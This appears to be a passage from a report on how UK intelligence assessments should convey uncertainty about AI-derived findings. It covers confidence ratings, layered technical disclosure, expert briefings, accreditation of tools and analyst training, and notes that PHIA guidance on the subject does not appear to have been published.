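Some facts, such as a tool's failures in fog, should affect both likelihood and confidence, which is a reasonable defence of the proposal. But the two adjustments can differ in size, and a single word does not help the analyst choose either one. The National Intelligence University paper on confidence levels reports that critics in the United States already complain that the same factors drive both likelihood and confidence, and that this confuses analysts and readers. A combined rating would add to that confusion.

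The rating would also be the same for every finding from a tool. If it replaced the confidence scores, analysts would lose the only number they have for telling a strong detection from a marginal one.

Keeping the two measures apart would be simpler. For the launcher, one line could give the share of similar detections that proved correct, corrected for the base rate, and the analyst could use it to choose the Yardstick term. Another line, in the AnCR statement, could describe the testing, for example "500 detections over two years, none in winter". The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require analysts to reference their products fully, and a reviewer could check both lines against test results more easily than the word "moderate".

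### Explaining a finding

Numbers are only part of what officials asked for, since they also wanted evidence they could follow. CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis* treats explanation as the process by which people and AI systems establish common ground. The two sides have to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. CREST divides the "why" into three levels, which the 400 accounts can illustrate:

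- A cluster is a group of features that typically occur together, such as the same text, the same hour and newly created accounts.
- A belief is a reason why the cluster occurs, such as one government controlling all the accounts.
- A policy justifies the belief and relates it to action, such as warning the public.

A classifier's confidence score usually covers only the identification of a cluster of coordinated accounts, not the judgment about who is behind them. The officials trusted AI more on events than on causes, which amounts to accepting the cluster and asking someone else to justify the attribution. An assessment could help by stating where the tool's contribution stops, as in "the tool identified the coordinated accounts; analysts attributed them to the government using other reporting."

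CREST also recommends that explanations suit their audience and, where necessary, give people information they can act on. An AnCR statement can do this by explaining how to increase confidence. CREST also says explanations should be interactive, which is harder to achieve in a written assessment because the reader cannot ask it questions. The guidelines come from CREST's theoretical framework, so researchers still need to test whether officials who receive such explanations make better decisions.

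An earlier CETaS study, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), consulted people involved in the work and reached a similar view about audiences. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study recommended that data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies each get explanations that match their expertise. It criticised existing technical explanations for concentrating on mathematics, and recommended standard language for discussing machine learning and a data science support service for analysts. Analysts could ask such a service what a tool's error rate means for a particular report, which no standard rating can show.

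### Layers of detail

Because the officials in the exercise differed so much in expertise, Hughes and colleagues recommend disclosing technical information in layers. Any reader should be able to understand the assessment, and those who want more could request details of the system's performance and limits, perhaps in a technical annex.

Putting technical detail in annexes available on request would spare most readers a page of statistics, but some may not know what to ask for. Only a minority of the officials requested technical detail, and the participant who felt unable to decide would probably not have known which annex to request. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, fewer than half of the people who could click through to the official probability ranges did so. A limitation that could change the decision therefore belongs in the assessment itself, in plain words, with the test results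 behind it in an annex.

Analysts also have to decide when to mention AI. Participants generally agreed that most finished assessments need only state that AI was used. Hughes and colleagues think even this might add needless complication if AI played a minor role, such as helping to check a source. One participant warned that details about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it extra weight and discard other evidence. At the other extreme, a mistake in the AI's output could invalidate the whole assessment.

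One workable test is to remove the AI output and see whether the judgement changes. At the border site, the photograph and the intercepted call together gave a 45% chance that a launcher was present, a "realistic possibility" on the Yardstick. The call alone would give about 8%, so the minister should know that the judgement depends on an image tool. If three human sources had already made a launcher's presence almost certain, removing the tool's output would hardly change the judgement.

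Hughes and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects, and the new data share the model's bias. The model then gives higher confidence scores to its predictions on those data. Suppose an image tool mistakes one army's fuel trucks for launchers and therefore directs satellites towards that army's depots. It will then mislabel many more trucks there, and an official could take the repeated detections as corroboration.

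### Briefings and accreditation

Participants regarded the technical expert present during the exercise as essential, and wanted expert briefings before making decisions. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend short, optional briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings that rely on AI-derived intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat would coordinate these briefings and draw on the government's network of Chief Scientific Advisers.

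A briefing would give officials someone to question, which could help those who would otherwise stay silent. Duke's experiments also support briefings, since people made better use of a confidence level when they knew why the analyst was uncertain. But attendance is optional, so the least confident officials could stay away. A briefing devoted to the AI evidence could also make that evidence seem more important than the human reporting beside it. The expert could reduce this risk by explaining how much the assessment would change without the tool.

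The researchers support their case for technical training with evidence from the Covid-19 Inquiry, which heard that Boris Johnson struggled with statistics and graphs when he was prime minister. The same evidence could equally support making assessments clearer. A prime minister who has trouble with graphs may get more from a sentence such as "of every 100 posts this tool flags, about 15 are genuine" than from training.

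Accreditation would reduce the burden on individual readers. Hughes and colleagues found that the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems, although the intelligence agencies had detailed policies on using them. They propose a formal accreditation programme to check each system's robustness, security and transparency, and to record its biases. Individual organisations would then decide whether the system suited a specific problem.

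Separating general approval from approval for a particular job is sensible, because a tool that works on one country's roads may fail on another's. But the proposed minimum requirements do not specifically include calibration, so an accredited tool could still give a score of 0.9 to detections that are right half the time. Accreditation would also have to expire or be reviewed, since models tend to get worse over time.

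Users may read too much into the word "accredited" and become more willing to follow every output of a tool, including its worst ones, much as the West Point cadets did after reading a description of thorough testing. It would be safer to name the task and conditions for which the organisation had approved the tool.

### Training to "build" trust

Hughes and colleagues recommend basic briefings on AI and its assurance processes for decision-makers and their staff, to "build their trust" in assessments that use AI. One of their original research questions asked how to achieve an "appropriate" level of trust. Anna Knack, lead author of the 2022 study, also spoke of maintaining "the appropriate level of trust", according to UKAuthority.

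The difference affects how to judge the training. Suppose officials are shown 100 sound AI findings and 100 flawed ones. Before a course, they accept 60 of the sound findings and 30 of the flawed ones, and afterwards they accept 85 and 55. The course has built trust, but the officials accept 25 more flawed findings as well as 25 more sound ones. If they instead accepted 75 sound findings and 15 flawed ones after the course, they would accept the same total as before, but their judgement would be much better.

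Increasing officials' trust in AI would be a reasonable aim if they were known to trust it too little, but the exercise could not establish this. The researchers also expect officials to ask for less assurance as they become comfortable with AI, and suggest that briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Comfort is a poor reason to stop asking questions compared with a long record of correct findings.

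The recommended training for analysts is more practical. Hughes and colleagues want the UK's Intelligence Assessment Academy to establish what training analysts need, and suggest that they should experiment with models in simulations and learn to challenge the outputs. In June 2026 Ellison set out a possible syllabus in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*. Analysts do not need to build or operate AI tools, in Ellison's view, but they should be able to answer three sets of questions:

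- What kind of question can the tool address, and is it one that the decision-maker needs answered?
- How large, sound and relevant was the training data, and is it comparable to the data in the present case?
- What does the output represent, for example a description, an estimate or a causal relationship, and what are its limitations?

An analyst assessing the launcher might answer that the tool classifies vehicles and cannot detect intent to attack, that its training images came from another country, and that its score is an estimate for one photograph. These answers would improve an assessment even if the analyst knew nothing about neural networks.

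Ellison argues that analysts cannot leave such questions to specialists, who are often not trained to consider them and may benefit from making a tool seem impressive. This would also be a reason to choose briefers who did not develop the system. For tasks that people could do themselves, Ellison suggests checking a sample of the tool's outputs against manual work. Evaluating outputs that no analyst could reproduce requires much more training.

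Ellison's companion paper, *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), also distinguishes estimating from patterns in data from predicting using a known mechanism. A tool might estimate next week's truck traffic at a depot from last year's counts, while an engineer can predict where a missile will land from the laws of motion. The truck estimate could fail as soon as the army changes its routine. Analysts who confuse the two may treat the estimate as if it were based on physical laws.

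Both papers argue for literacy training without testing a course. Their case is plausible, but in the West Point study, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice. Even a trained analyst who asks about a model's training data may get no answer from the developer. Model cards, which Hughes and colleagues describe as standard records of a model's training data, intended use and limitations, would help if they reached the analyst along with the output. Even then, as Ellison notes, many intelligence questions concern events with no close precedent, for which comparable data may not exist.

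### Whether the official guidance has appeared

The 2024 study's first recommendation was that PHIA should write guidance on communicating uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence. The guidance would set standard terms for AI-related caveats and explain when an assessment should mention AI. PHIA does not appear to have published any such guidance.

When the study came out, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said the government would "carefully consider" its findings, according to the UK Government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. He did not commit the government to issuing the guidance. The announcement cited the Generative AI Framework for HMG as work already under way, but that framework is for government staff in general. Dstl's booklet on AI in intelligence analysis is closer to the subject, but it came out nine months before the recommendation.

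PHIA's March 2025 guidance on explaining uncertainty does not mention AI. As of June 2026, its web page listed no updates since publication. The Joint Intelligence Organisation lists the impact of emerging technologies among its projects, but the standards it names are the Yardstick and the Common Analytical Standards.

Classified guidance may exist, but outsiders have little way of knowing. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, had to rely on limited public information and practice in other countries to infer how UK agencies use AI.

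Even without new guidance, analysts could do much of what the recommendation asks by describing a tool's weaknesses in the AnCR statement. But without a common rule, one assessment body might do this while another writes only "AI was used", and a minister could wrongly conclude that the second body's tool was safer.
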